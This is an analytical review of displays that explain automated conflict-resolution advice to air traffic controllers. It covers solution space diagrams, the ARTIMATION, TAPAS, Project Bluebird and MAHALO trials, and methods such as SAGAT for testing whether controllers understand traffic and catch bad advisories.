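The third experiment added a display of safe changes in timing. Participants' strategies and the efficiency of the results varied greatly. The display left participants free to work in their own way but did little to make up for a lack of expertise.

In *Real-Time Visual Analytics Interfaces to Strengthen Human-Automation Collaboration*, Zohrevandi (2022) designed four displays and tested two of them with air traffic controllers and novices, using a simulated version of today's radar display for comparison. One, ATL-Viz, arranges conflicts along a curved timeline. When the user selects a conflict, a compact symbol shows the headings and rates of climb available to each aircraft. The user can move lines across the symbol to explore a change in either. Zohrevandi concludes that the designs guided both groups' decisions towards the goals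 of the work while letting them follow their own strategies. This fits Klomp's findings fairly well, although guiding someone towards a good decision does not necessarily improve their understanding of the traffic.

If the displays did build understanding, some of it should remain after people stop using them. *Ecological Approach to Train Air Traffic Control* reports a test of this with 16 students. One group trained with an ecological display and the other by instruction, and then both controlled traffic on an ordinary radar screen. Their overall performance did not differ significantly. The ecological group seemed to reflect more before acting, which delayed their instructions but occasionally helped them solve a kind of conflict they had not met before. With so few students, this is only weak evidence, and a delay is a disadvantage when the forbidden zone is widening.

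### Crowding, altitude and wind

Every nearby aircraft can add a wedge to the diagram. With 20 aircraft at the same level, the diagram for one of them could contain 19 wedges, which might leave only scattered gaps. Designers can reduce the number of wedges by showing only the conflicts that will arise soon. Van Dam and colleagues count a conflict only if it lies within the next five minutes. With that limit, a heading can look safe even though it leads to a conflict in six minutes.

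*Ecological Approach to Pilot Situation Awareness*, a thesis from Delft, warns that as designers add more constraints, the display may become too complex to use without an automated advisory. The coloured areas would then mainly help the pilot judge the advice. This is useful, but it partly reverses the original idea that people would find the solution themselves.

Altitude is harder to add. The diagram treats all traffic as if it were at one level, so it cannot show the simplest solution to many conflicts, which is to stop a climb. Aircraft changing level also make it less reliable. If the diagram leaves out traffic at other altitudes, it may omit an aircraft that is about to climb into conflict, and if it includes all traffic, it marks some safe headings as unsafe.

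One remedy is a second display that shows the traffic from the side. Heylen, van Dam and Mulder (2009) designed one for pilots, with coloured areas that show how the aircraft's performance and the surrounding traffic limit a climb or descent. Based on a questionnaire, they reported that pilots were considerably more aware of traffic in vertical conflicts. In *Integration of conflict resolution automation and vertical situation display*, Trapsilawati, Chen and Wickens (2021) combined a side view for controllers with automation that resolves conflicts, and reported better situation awareness.

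These two results on awareness are more encouraging than those on acceptance, perhaps because both concern altitude. A radar screen already shows horizontal positions as a picture but gives altitude as a number beside each aircraft, so controllers have more to gain from a picture of altitude. However, an improvement from a side view is not evidence that the horizontal diagram helps. A second view also takes up space, and it demands attention because the controller has to find the same aircraft in both views.

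Wind is a problem because the red area has a sharp edge, while the forecast behind it is uncertain. A wind that affects both aircraft equally does not change their relative motion if they hold their headings and airspeeds. But they start 57 miles apart, and the wind may differ between the two places. Suppose A turns right by 11 degrees, for a predicted miss distance of 5.4 miles, and then an unexpected headwind slows B to 460 knots. The miss distance falls to 4.4 miles, which breaks the rule even though the diagram had marked A's new heading as safe. After a turn of 15 degrees, the same wind would leave 6.5 miles.

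Klomp lists the fixed borders and the lack of a vertical dimension as limitations, and argues that the definition of the safe area should include uncertainty. Until it does, the simplest protection is a buffer, such as a paler zone around the red one for miss distances between 5 and 8 miles. However, a buffer wide enough for the worst wind would also cover many safe headings, and in heavy traffic it might leave no headings uncovered.

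Errors in the data are harder to guard against. If the software has the wrong speed for B, it will probably use that speed both to choose its advice and to draw the diagram, so the faulty advice will appear well outside the red area. The diagram can help a controller find bad reasoning, but the controller needs an independent source, such as the pilot, to find bad data.

### Safe, but why this one?

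In the example with three aircraft, left turns of 11 degrees or more and right turns of 25 degrees or more are safe. If the software recommends turning left by 15 degrees, the diagram shows that the turn is safe, but not why the software chose 15 degrees over 12, or left over right. Controllers often do not need to know why, but those who want to predict what the software will do next, or find out why it treats two similar conflicts differently, also need some information about the software.

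Berning (2021), in *Ecological Approach to Increase Agent Transparency in Semi-Automated Air Traffic Control*, tested two versions of the travel space representation that also showed the constraints guiding a particular path-planning algorithm. Each version had several levels of detail. One started with the system's goal and then added the physical implications, and the other used the reverse order.

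Ten participants answered questions about why the algorithm had made its decisions. When given more detail, they understood the decisions significantly better and also felt that they did. The version that began with the goal worked better for questions about the algorithm's strategy, but participants found the reverse order more useful for predicting its reasons.

This is better evidence about understanding than acceptance rates, because the participants' answers could be right or wrong. It also suggests that adding some information about the algorithm improves a picture of the traffic's constraints. But the traffic in Berning's experiment stood still, so participants did not have to study the algorithm while aircraft were approaching each other. The experiment also did not measure their awareness of the traffic, which the extra detail could have reduced.

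### Planning a path inside the safe area

An alternative to adding an algorithm's reasoning to the display is to build the algorithm out of the display. Zou and colleagues did this in 2026 with solution space path planning, which finds a route through other traffic by calculating a safe area at every step:

1. From the aircraft's position, the software marks all the points on a grid that it could reach in a straight line without a conflict. It leaves out those that need too sharp a turn or would cause too much delay.
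2. For each point, it adds the flight time so far to the time needed to fly straight from there to the exit.
3. It moves to the point with the lowest total among all those found so far, and calculates a new safe area from there. It repeats this until it reaches the exit.

The fastest version turns each moving aircraft into a fixed obstacle. For a given starting point and speed, the software calculates where a conflict would begin on each heading and joins these places into a zone on the map. The zone blocks the points behind it. In the published pictures, the zones are red and the points that the search explored are green. The user can hover over a zone to see which aircraft caused it.

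Zou and colleagues tested the planner in simulations of a sector above the Netherlands, with 20 aircraft entering at once at the same altitude. They allowed delays of up to five minutes, turns of up to 60 degrees and up to five new waypoints. The fastest version found a conflict-free path for 98.95% of the aircraft, with an average delay of 15 seconds. With only one new waypoint, as in the travel space representation, it succeeded for 91.25%. It took about 3 milliseconds per aircraft, well within the researchers' target of a tenth of a second, so a controller could drag an aircraft's route and see the results immediately.

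The search failed for about 21 of the 2,000 aircraft in those simulations (a success rate of 98.95%), and each of these stayed on its original direct route. The search can miss a path that exists because it keeps only one way of arriving at each point, and arriving from another direction might have allowed a different turn. A more thorough version succeeded for 99.20% of aircraft but took about 28 times as long. Zou and colleagues suggest using it when the faster one fails.

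Like the novices in Klomp's first experiment, the planner tends to choose paths close to the edge of the safe area, because it minimizes delay. Zou and colleagues tried rewarding extra distance from other aircraft, using a version of the planner that calculates the distances directly. With two aircraft, one setting raised the average separation from 36 to 43 miles and added about 18 seconds of delay. With 20 aircraft, the same setting raised it by only 2 miles and added about a minute of delay. These separations are averages over all pairs of aircraft, so they do not show how many tight solutions remained.

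The planner also shares most of the diagram's limits. It works at one altitude with constant speeds, and ignores wind errors and the time aircraft take to turn. Its choice of path is simpler to explain than a neural network's, because it searches for the shortest flight time and the red zones show what blocked the more direct routes. Nobody has yet tested whether controllers can follow that explanation for a path with five waypoints.

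A detour may also result from the order in which the software plans the aircraft, which the red zones do not show. The software plans one aircraft at a time, and each new path has to avoid all the earlier ones. A controller might therefore see that flight B blocks flight A without realising that flight A would have had the direct route if it had been planned first. With the most exact method of checking for conflicts, changing the order usually made no difference to how many aircraft the software found a path for, but with the least exact method, the success rate in a typical scenario could vary by 10 to 15 percentage points.

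## Explaining a proposed manoeuvre to a controller

Software has advised the Madrid controller to turn the climbing airliner 15 degrees to the right, and the two aircraft will be closest in four minutes. Designers have tried at least five ways of putting such an advisory on a screen. The table applies each to this case, with invented details:

| Display | What the controller sees |
|---|---|
| Bare solution | The new path, with "right 15°" at the turning point and "7 miles" where the aircraft pass |
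| Ranked table | The time and miss distance of the conflict, then the right turn, then other manoeuvres in order of merit |
| Heat map | Green areas where the climbing aircraft could fly safely, and red areas where it could not |
| Storyboard | Pictures of the turn, the pass and the return to the route, then a less efficient alternative and a late solution |
| Highlighting | Rings around the cruising airliner and the third aircraft at 36,000 feet |

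A European project called ARTIMATION compared three of these directly: the bare solution, the heat map and the storyboard.

### The ARTIMATION trial

Hurter, Degas and colleagues (2024), in *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, describe a tool that resolves conflicts with a genetic algorithm. The algorithm starts with a set of candidate solutions, each giving a path, changed or unchanged, for every aircraft involved. It scores each candidate on how long any conflict lasts, how long the paths are and how many instructions the controller would have to give. It keeps mostly the best candidates, with a few weaker ones to widen the search, then combines and alters them and scores the results. After many rounds, the best candidate becomes the advisory.

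Such a search produces many scored paths but no reasons. To build the heat map, the software blurs each path and adds them together, so that areas with many safe paths turn green and areas with many conflicting ones turn red. In a published example with three aircraft, the controller can see that two must turn left, and can judge how long each turn can wait from where green changes to red.

The storyboard shows the controller the solution step by step. It may also show an alternative, and it includes a "limit" solution, which is what the controller would have to do if they delayed acting.

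Although Hurter and colleagues call the bare solution the "black box", it shows the instructions along the new paths, in the order the controller should give them, and the smallest distance between the aircraft. The tools that controllers in the trial already knew show a conflict but not a solution.

Twenty-one people took part in 2022. The paper's abstract lists 10 experts and 11 students, but the body lists 11 experts and 10 students. The body is probably right, because it also breaks the experts down by job into seven instructors and four former controllers who had moved into research or training, which makes 11. The students were about to leave their training centre for their first control centres.

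For each conflict, participants watched 45 seconds of traffic and then studied one display for up to 60 seconds, though they could move on after 30. They then drew the solution they themselves would give and answered questions. Each participant used every display on three conflicts, the first as a warm-up, and the order of the displays varied.

Across the whole group, participants rated their understanding higher with the bare solution than with the storyboard (p = 0.030). They also rated the bare solution as more acceptable, meaning that they liked it and would want to use it, than the heat map (p = 0.033) or the storyboard (p < 0.001). Trust did not differ significantly between the displays. In the interviews, all 11 experts and six students preferred the bare solution, while three students chose the heat map and one chose the storyboard. The paper also says that students generally favoured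 the heat map, which is hard to reconcile with that count.

Ratings of whether the display had improved awareness of the conflict showed the opposite pattern, averaging 3.00 out of 5 for the bare solution, 3.11 for the heat map and 3.22 for the storyboard, where 3 meant "neither agree nor disagree". *Usage of more transparent and explainable conflict resolution algorithm* (Hurter, Degas and colleagues, 2022), an earlier account of the trial, gives the same three averages for nine experts tested that July, so they evidently don't describe all 21 participants. For nine people, these averages mean totals of 27, 28 and 29 points. If two experts had each changed one rating by a single point, the bare solution and the storyboard could have tied. The 2022 account nevertheless concludes that more explanation increases awareness, but these differences are far too small to support that.

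CORDIS's official summary of the project, *Transparent Artificial Intelligence and Automation to Air Traffic Management Systems*, describes the outcome as "operational feasibility and partial trust". It also credits the method with shortening training, although neither paper on the conflict trial reports measuring training time.

### Why the experts preferred the bare solution

Controllers may not need explanations when time is short. Hurter and colleagues recommend leaving explanations out of urgent decisions and using them in training and reviews. The experts mostly cited a lack of time, and one remarked that controllers have "one second to understand the proposal by a tool".

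The trial did not test that reason, because everyone had at least 30 seconds with every display. Participants also dealt with one conflict at a time and had no other traffic to control while they read. The storyboard would probably have done even worse on a real shift. The drawings could have been used to check what participants understood, but the published results come from questionnaires, interviews and physiological recordings.

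The nine experts' average ratings point to a different problem:

| Statement | Conflicts | Bare solution | Heat map | Storyboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The solution was easy to understand" | Easy | 4.56 | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| | Hard | 3.89 | 3.11 | 3.11 |
| "I understand why the proposed solution has been generated" | Easy | 4.33 | 4.33 | 4.22 |
| | Hard | 3.44 | 3.44 | 3.44 |

In the easy conflicts, the experts felt they knew why the software had chosen its solution whichever display they used, so there was little left to explain. In the hard conflicts, their understanding could have improved, but neither the heat map nor the storyboard improved it. Both also made the solution itself harder to understand. Nine people's opinions of their own understanding are weak evidence, but they suggest that the experts needed an explanation in the hard conflicts and that the ones they got failed. The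 2024 analysis merges the two statements into one score, which hides this difference.

The experts' complaints also suggest that the displays were poorly chosen. The coloured areas covered information on the radar screen and made it hard to tell which aircraft were in conflict. Controllers normally take red as a signal to act at once, so it was a bad colour for a place where no aircraft was going. The storyboard seemed to need its own screen.

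The heat map also has a less obvious fault, which is that its colours depend on where the algorithm searched. A safe area that the algorithm barely searched may stay blank, and the blurring shifts the boundary between safe and unsafe areas. A solution space diagram avoids both problems because the software calculates its red areas from the traffic. Maastricht's controllers work with such red zones every day, so controllers evidently don't object to coloured zones in themselves.

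Some experts wanted to know which criteria the algorithm was using, but none of the displays showed them. The algorithm tended to move few aircraft, whereas the experts would often have moved several to avoid penalising one flight too heavily. An instructor could explain the criteria in training.

Hurter and colleagues also suspect that the experts favoured the bare solution partly because it resembled tools they had used for years, and that a short briefing could hardly make the other two feel as natural. As evidence, they cite an index of attraction or aversion, calculated from brain recordings by comparing activity on the two sides of the forehead. For experts, the index was higher with the storyboard than with the bare solution (p = 0.088). For students, it was highest with the heat map (p = 0.07 against the storyboard and 0.1 against the bare solution). The researchers suggest that experts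 liked the storyboard instinctively and rejected it on reflection. But none of these differences reaches the usual significance threshold of 0.05, and an instinctive liking for a picture is weak evidence that it helps controllers separate aircraft.

The students' preferences are better evidence for familiarity. Students had less experience with existing tools, and all four people who preferred a richer display were students. If expertise made no difference, this would happen about 3.5% of the time. However, the two groups also used the advice differently. Experts usually compared the software's solution with one of their own, while students gave both solutions equal weight. Someone who already has a solution mainly needs to see where the software's differs, and the bare solution is good for that.

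Familiarity probably accounts for some of the experts' unanimity, but it does not explain why most students agreed with them, or why the richer displays did not make the reasons for hard solutions any clearer. Poorly chosen displays and a shortage of time together explain more. A trial could distinguish between these explanations by giving experts several weeks of practice with a tidier storyboard, then measuring how quickly they catch a bad advisory with each display.

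### The TAPAS conflict table

The TAPAS project used decision trees to explain delays to flow managers, but it gave controllers no such explanations. Valle and colleagues reasoned that a controller would have no time for them and that the facts of a conflict would mostly be clear without them. Their conflict tool used a neural network that could turn an aircraft by 10 or 20 degrees, change its altitude or speed slightly, or send it directly to a later point on its route. The display showed the facts behind each decision but not how the network had weighed them.

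Its main table listed the aircraft in each conflict, their altitudes, the separation rule they would break, and when the conflict would start, reach its closest point and end. A red bar combined the shortfall in separation with the aircraft's closing speed. Another column listed any earlier conflicts and instructions that had caused the present one. The flow managers lacked this kind of information when a flight was delayed because of measures taken elsewhere. A second table ranked possible instructions by how likely they were to solve the conflict, and a three-dimensional map showed the flight paths.

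Spanish controllers used the tool for three days on simulated traffic in two high-altitude sectors near Madrid, working without the planning colleague who would normally help them. They thought they would need only a few of the fields:

- the identities of the aircraft in conflict;
- the time left before the conflict;
- the separation at the closest point of approach;
- the best solution;
- when or where to send the aircraft back to its planned route.

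The controllers wanted one solution by default, with the option to look for others. The map showed them nothing they couldn't already see on the radar screen.

This list is close to ARTIMATION's bare solution but adds the return to the route. A controller who turns an aircraft has to remember to turn it back once it is safe, and can forget when busy. Valle and colleagues also warn that advice that omits the return may reduce trust.

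The team first put the tables on a second screen and later moved them onto the radar screen. The controllers found this very useful because they no longer had to look away from the traffic. A few fields fit there easily, whereas ARTIMATION's experts complained that the heat map covered the radar picture. Valle and colleagues did not measure how much the move helped, but where information is displayed can affect how much attention it takes.

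Controllers in the TAPAS trial tended to accept a workable solution even when they would have chosen another. ARTIMATION's experts were more reluctant, and one feared being out of the loop after following someone else's plan. Perhaps the TAPAS controllers had less time to object because the traffic was moving. Accepting a solution that is merely different does no harm, but the same habit could lead controllers to accept a bad one.

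In the malfunction tests, which bear on that risk, the controller noticed every failure, took over and resolved the remaining conflicts. This is better evidence of awareness than a questionnaire, because the controllers had to know what should have been happening. It does not show that the tables helped, since the team did not repeat the failures without them, and the radar screen alone may have been enough. The type of failure also matters, because controllers will notice sooner if a tool stops resolving conflicts than if it proposes a plausible turn based on a wrong speed. The controllers asked for the tool to warn them when it was malfunctioning, so even they did not want to rely on spotting failures themselves.

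### Minutes ahead and a day ahead

Valle and colleagues conclude from the two TAPAS trials that the right amount of explanation depends on how far ahead the operator is working. Users appreciated explanations in training but did not look into them much further once they understood the approach. Controllers working minutes ahead thought the tables were enough.

The conclusion is sensible, but the comparison supports it less strongly than it appears to. The designers had left out any explanation of the network's choices, so the controllers could not reject one, and the conflict trial shows only that they did not miss having one. ARTIMATION provides some of the missing evidence, since its experts saw richer displays and rejected them.

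Besides time, the jobs differed in how easily a person could check a proposal. A controller can check a turn against the few aircraft near it on the radar screen, but nobody can check 1,500 delays by eye. The controllers may have wanted less explanation because their problem was small enough for them to check the solution themselves.

A conflict among several aircraft would help to separate the effects of difficulty in checking and lack of time, because it is both hard to check and urgent. If difficulty mattered most, controllers should want more explanation in these conflicts. ARTIMATION's participants mostly said the opposite. They saw little use for the tool when only two aircraft were in conflict and thought the solution alone might help with three or more, but they considered the heat map and storyboard less suitable as conflicts became more complex. Lack of time therefore seems to matter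 more. This is awkward, because controllers would rely on the software most when they had the least chance to find out why it was right.

Both projects address this by using training to build controllers' understanding beforehand. The controllers Fennedy and colleagues interviewed also mostly wanted explanations for non-urgent purposes, such as writing reports. But training covers only how the software generally behaves, so controllers still need a quick way to see which factors it used in a particular conflict.

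### Highlighting the aircraft that mattered

Controllers need almost no time to read markings on the aircraft that influenced a decision. Project Bluebird, a partnership between the UK air traffic provider NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, has tried such markings with two agents that control simulated traffic by themselves. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes how the agents work. Hawk follows a decision tree of rules drawn from expert interviews and training material. One set of rules keeps aircraft apart, and another shortens their routes and gets them to their cruising levels sooner. Falcon represents each flight's plan as a series of points and altitudes, then repeatedly adjusts the plans to search for a safe and efficient combination.

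In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) report what controllers said aloud as they watched two agents, Hawk and Falcon. When a controller selected an aircraft, the display circled the others that had constrained the agent's decisions about it. Hawk's display circled any aircraft that might come too close to the selected one, and Falcon's also circled aircraft that affected those aircraft in turn. Falcon's display showed its complete plans as coloured lines, but Hawk's had none to show because Hawk plans only its next instruction. Both displays listed recent instructions.

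The circles helped the controllers find mistakes. In one case, Hawk had marked an aircraft as relevant because a faster one was behind it, but the second aircraft was only 12 knots faster, which a controller called "basically nothing". At that rate, an aircraft 10 miles behind would take 25 minutes to close to within 5 miles. The controllers could see that Hawk was being too cautious and why, which a display showing only the instruction would not have told them.

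The circles helped less when the agent failed to do something. The controllers could not understand why Hawk kept steering an aircraft that it could have returned to its own navigation. This is the same final step that the TAPAS controllers wanted in their table. Falcon's plans covered such steps, but one controller found them "a lot to interpret". Procter and colleagues conclude that Hawk was easier to follow and that Falcon needs better displays. They call their findings preliminary and report no scores or number of participants, so the sessions are useful for finding problems but cannot show how often highlighting helps.

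The controllers often judged the agents' work to be below professional standards, and their trust fell as they saw the agents repeat mistakes. Grades reported by Carvell and colleagues suggest that this judgement was sound. Instructors assessed each agent on three half-hour exercises from the NATS course for new trainees. In January 2025, Falcon was satisfactory only at handing aircraft to neighbouring sectors as agreed, and Hawk was not satisfactory in any area. By August, after its developers had revised it, Hawk was satisfactory in every area assessed except safety. In a separate check, at least seven instructors graded each of 19 runs, and they agreed with each other about as well on the agents as on human trainees.

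Both agents failed on safety, although neither let any aircraft come too close to each other. The instructors wanted every instruction to keep aircraft safe even if no further instruction followed, for example because the radio had failed. A controller can do this by stopping a climb 1,000 feet below another aircraft until the two have passed. Hawk failed to ensure separation in this way six times and gave one unsafe instruction.

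By this standard, the bare solution is incomplete. The Madrid advisory predicts a miss distance of 7 miles, but the aircraft then stays on its new heading until the controller turns it back. If the radio failed, the aircraft might fly into another conflict, which the predicted miss distance does not account for. Showing where the aircraft would go without another instruction would let the controller check for this, but would add a line to the screen.

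Software can also highlight aircraft without an agent. In *Learning to Explain Air Traffic Situation*, Chai, Yoon and Lee (2025) trained a model on four months of arrivals and departures around Incheon airport in South Korea. To predict an aircraft's path, the model gives every other aircraft an attention score, which sets how much that aircraft's movements count in the prediction. In their example, one arriving aircraft has a low score in the prediction for another until a shortcut puts it ahead in the landing order, and then its score rises sharply.

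A controller might find that useful, but the researchers have not yet tested it with controllers and say nobody knows how well the scores match what controllers attend to. The scores also describe a model of past traffic, so they would not explain an advisory from different software, which might have ignored the highlighted aircraft.

### Explaining software that learned by trial and error

Hawk's rules make it easy to identify the relevant aircraft. Reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards as the TAPAS networks did, has no such rules. One common substitute is a saliency map, which shows how strongly each input affects the output. Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, used one with a network that steers one simulated aircraft around a circular no-fly zone. At each step, the network estimates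 the future reward for turning 5 degrees left, turning 5 degrees right or going straight, and picks the action with the highest estimate. The software then calculates how much a small change in each input would change that estimate, and draws the results as bars.

The bars for the zone's position are tallest when the aircraft passes the zone, and the bar for the distance to the target is tallest near the end of the flight. A tall bar doesn't tell a controller why the network chose a particular turn, although the pattern looks like a sensible set of priorities. If moving closer to the zone lowered all three estimates by the same amount, the bar would be tall but the network would still choose the same turn. The zone also appears to have stayed in one place throughout, so the network had no examples from which to learn the effect of moving it. Mehmeti and colleagues ran no tests with people,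 and they present the work as a first step in a simplified setting.

Hamm (2026), in *Explainable RL agents for conflict resolution in air traffic control*, tested explanations with people. The thesis covers three methods. Saliency maps show which aircraft most influenced the agent. Action heat maps show where its choice would change from one manoeuvre to another. The third method is an agent that uses readable rules to switch between following the route and avoiding traffic, so a display can show which of the two it is doing.

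In a study with 26 people from industry and science, understanding improved by 19% to 61%, depending on the task, while trust rose by only 0.22 on a five-point scale. That difference is encouraging if the aim is to help people judge an agent correctly, since knowing how it works can reveal its faults as well as its strengths.

Hamm's results probably don't contradict ARTIMATION's, where extra displays did not improve understanding, because the tasks were so different. Hamm's participants were trying to understand an agent, much as an engineer or a trainee would, while ARTIMATION's had a conflict to solve. The action heat map also gives more useful information than ARTIMATION's heat map, because it shows how far the situation would have to change before the agent acted differently. For the Madrid advisory, that might be the climb rate above which the turn becomes unnecessary. Testing whether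 a controller could use such a map with traffic waiting would require a different trial.

### Replaying the software's decisions

If explanations belong mostly in training and review, designers can give them a separate display. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for Mallard, another Project Bluebird agent, which is meant for future airspace where aircraft follow fixed lanes using satellite navigation. Mallard classifies each predicted conflict by whether the aircraft are level, climbing or descending, the angle between their paths, and their relative speeds. It then works through a ranked list of remedies, such as moving both aircraft to parallel lanes, sending one lower or sending one higher.

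Before accepting a remedy, Mallard simulates the whole sector for up to an hour ahead, varying the wind and how quickly pilots respond. It also checks what would happen if aircraft received no instructions for 15 minutes, a test similar to the safety standard that Hawk and Falcon failed. If a remedy creates another conflict, Mallard tries to solve that too. If it can't find a safe plan for everyone within three successive changes, it backs up and tries something else.

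The training display keeps a history of this process. A controller or instructor can drag a slider through time to see each conflict, how Mallard classified it, which remedy it chose and how the flight plans changed. Unlike a single picture, the history could show, for example, that an aircraft with no conflict on its original path descended because an earlier remedy had put another aircraft in its way.

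Kent and colleagues propose a much plainer display for use on shift, showing the planned paths, the instructions ready to issue, and any conflicts, along with suggested solutions. The reasoning would stay hidden unless the controller asked for it. The division closely follows what ARTIMATION's participants recommended.

Active UK controllers and instructors have reviewed Mallard's classifications and remedies in walkthroughs, and said its logic broadly resembled their own. Kent and colleagues have built prototypes of both displays but have not yet evaluated them with controllers. A replay will need careful labelling, because Mallard stops at the first safe plan it finds. If a trainee asks why it sent an aircraft down instead of up, the answer may be that descending comes earlier in the list and Mallard never tested the climb.

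## Testing whether a display improves understanding

Most of the evidence so far on whether these displays help comes from asking people who had just used them, as with ARTIMATION's self-ratings. But people can like a display, feel they understand the traffic, and still be wrong about it. A better test compares two displays with the same software, includes some bad advice from that software, and measures understanding with questions that have right answers.

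Suppose a design team wants to improve the Madrid advisory and compares two versions. The plain version shows only "turn right 15 degrees" and the new path. The richer version adds the climb rate the software assumed and a ring around the third aircraft at 36,000 feet. Controllers work similar traffic and receive equally good advice with both. Before the trial, the team writes down what would count as failure, such as controllers catching no more of the bad advisories, or losing track of other aircraft while they read the extra details. Otherwise the team could choose whichever measure favours the richer version. With seven independent measures and two equally good displays, there is a 30% chance that at least one measure will show a significant difference by luck.

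### Questions while the traffic is frozen

In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley developed, researchers stop the simulation at moments the operator cannot predict, blank the screens and ask about the situation. They then check the answers against what was really happening. For the Madrid advisory, they might ask these questions:

| Level | About the traffic | About the automation |
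|---|---|---|
| Perception | What altitude is the climbing airliner passing? | Which aircraft has the software advised you to turn? |
| Comprehension | Whose level must the climbing airliner cross? | Why did the software not advise stopping the climb? |
| Projection | If nobody acts, how close will the two airliners come? | If the airliner climbs faster than expected, will the advice change? |

Questions about the automation need more care. Researchers should not ask for anything that only one display shows. A question about the assumed climb rate would favour the richer display, because a controller could read the number without understanding why it mattered. The question about a faster climb is fairer, because a controller with the plain display could work out the answer from the traffic. Researchers can determine the correct answer by rerunning the software with a faster climb.

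The two columns also need separate scores. A controller who has lost track of the rest of the sector might still explain the advisory perfectly, and averaging the scores would hide that loss.

SAGAT has the best record of the available measures. *Measuring Situation Awareness*, which draws together 14 earlier reviews, reports that the technique detected the difference researchers expected in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 that followed the proper procedure. Both figures may be too high, because they come from Endsley's own reviews of the technique and because studies that find nothing are less likely to be published.

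The recommended procedure is demanding. Participants need three to five practice runs, and each scenario should have at least two or three freezes. The first freeze should come no earlier than three minutes in, and the rest should follow at random intervals of three to six minutes. Each freeze should last no more than two minutes and include about 10 to 15 questions.

SAGAT is often criticized for testing memory, since a working controller can look at the screen. The reviews found no relationship between SAGAT scores and working memory, which partly answers this objection. A harder problem is that participants learn from the questions what to look for. A controller who has to name the third aircraft at the first freeze will probably watch for a similar one before the second, even with the plain display. Asking about different parts of the traffic each time reduces this effect but does not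 remove it.

### Questions while the traffic keeps moving

In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the operator answers questions while the simulation keeps running and the screens stay on. Researchers measure the accuracy and speed of the answers, on the theory that someone with a good picture of the traffic either knows the answer or knows where to look. The method seems well suited to testing a display, since a good display should make information quick to find.

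But answering SPAM questions takes attention away from the work. In six of 15 studies reviewed in *Measuring Situation Awareness*, SPAM harmed performance or raised workload, while none of 11 studies found such an effect for SAGAT. SPAM also detected the expected difference in 64% of studies, less often than SAGAT did. Operators can usually postpone a question until they are less busy, so SPAM may not measure awareness when it is worst.

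Mercer and colleagues used SPAM in their NASA simulation, asking a yes-or-no question every three minutes. The controllers answered 70% to 78% of the questions correctly, but guessing alone would give 50%. If they guessed whenever they did not know, they knew the answers to only about 41% to 56% of the questions. The response times are also hard to interpret. When software detected the conflicts, the screen was blank for part of the time, so the controllers may have needed the extra second to find the aircraft in question.

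### Self-ratings and eye movements

In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), operators rate themselves after a run. The short form covers the demands on their attention, the attention they could supply, and their understanding. The score is understanding − (demand − supply). A display that makes the work feel easier therefore raises the score, even if the operator understands no more than before.

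Self-ratings also depend on people knowing what they missed. A controller who never noticed an aircraft has no reason to rate their own awareness lower. According to *Measuring Situation Awareness*, SART scores generally have little or no correlation with SAGAT scores, and self-ratings mainly measure confidence. Confidence is still worth recording with each SAGAT answer, because a controller who is sure of a wrong answer is less likely to check it.

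More elaborate methods can have the same weakness. *A Dynamic Bayesian and Machine Learning Framework for Quantitative Evaluation and Prediction* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2026) estimates the awareness of nuclear plant operators from factors such as training and stress. Its neural network predicts SART scores with an average error of 13.8%. Because operators rate their own awareness on SART, even a perfect prediction would only show how aware they would say they were.

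Eye tracking can record whether a controller looked at the third aircraft, and for how long, without interrupting the work, but it cannot show whether the controller understood what the aircraft meant for the advisory. Of ten studies that compared eye movements with SAGAT or a variant, four found a significant correlation. A long look at an explanation is especially ambiguous, because the controller might find the explanation useful or confusing. Eye tracking is probably best for explaining another result. For example, if controllers with the richer display still accept a bad turn, the recording can show whether they ever looked at the ring.

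Researchers also need to measure what operators do. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate association between awareness and task performance. A controller can understand a conflict but act too late, or misunderstand it and still get a good result by luck. Performance is most informative when the automation is wrong, because a controller can do well just by accepting correct advice.

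### Why acceptance is a poor measure

A good display should make controllers accept sound advice more often and unsound advice less often. The two effects can cancel out in the overall acceptance rate. Suppose a controller receives 100 advisories with each of two displays, and 10 of each 100 are wrong:

| | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Sound advisories accepted, out of 90 | 77 | 83 |
| Wrong advisories accepted, out of 10 | 8 | 2 |
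| Total accepted | 85 | 85 |
| Correct decisions | 79 | 91 |

The controller accepts 85% of advisories with either display, but accepts four times as many wrong ones with display A. Counting correct decisions reveals a difference between the displays here, but it can also mislead. A controller who accepted every advisory would make 90 correct decisions, nearly as many as with display B, but would catch none of the errors. Rejecting a sound turn usually does little harm if the controller issues another safe one, whereas accepting a wrong turn could bring two aircraft too close together. Researchers should therefore report acceptance of sound and wrong advice separately.

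Human-AI researchers call the underlying skill appropriate reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses a definition in which people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Accepting incorrect advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance.

*Trustworthy AI* (2025), a study of UK air traffic control, found that controllers work safely even though their current tools are not always dependable. Controllers learn from experience and from each other when a tool is likely to be wrong and how to work around it. A new display should help them learn this sooner.

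### The MAHALO trial

The European project MAHALO tested whether air traffic controllers respond better to advice that resembles their own solutions, and to advice that comes with more information. Westin, Borst and colleagues reported the results in 2022 in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*. The project recruited 34 controllers but left two out of the analysis because their data contained errors. Of the remaining 32, 18 took part in Italy and 14 in Sweden.

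The controllers first solved 36 conflicts by hand, so that the researchers could record their habits. Four to six weeks later, they supervised an automated agent that handled routine tasks and proposed a turn for each conflict. The advisories varied in two ways:

| Level | Conformance | Transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Low | An "optimal" solution that ignored the controllers' habits | A line showing the advised heading |
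| Medium | A solution based on the habits of the whole group | The line and a solution space diagram |
| High | A solution based on the controller's own habits | The line, the diagram and a text explanation that gave the intended miss distance |

Each controller worked through all nine combinations for two conflicts, making 18 runs. The controllers could accept or change an advisory, but only those in Sweden could reject it.

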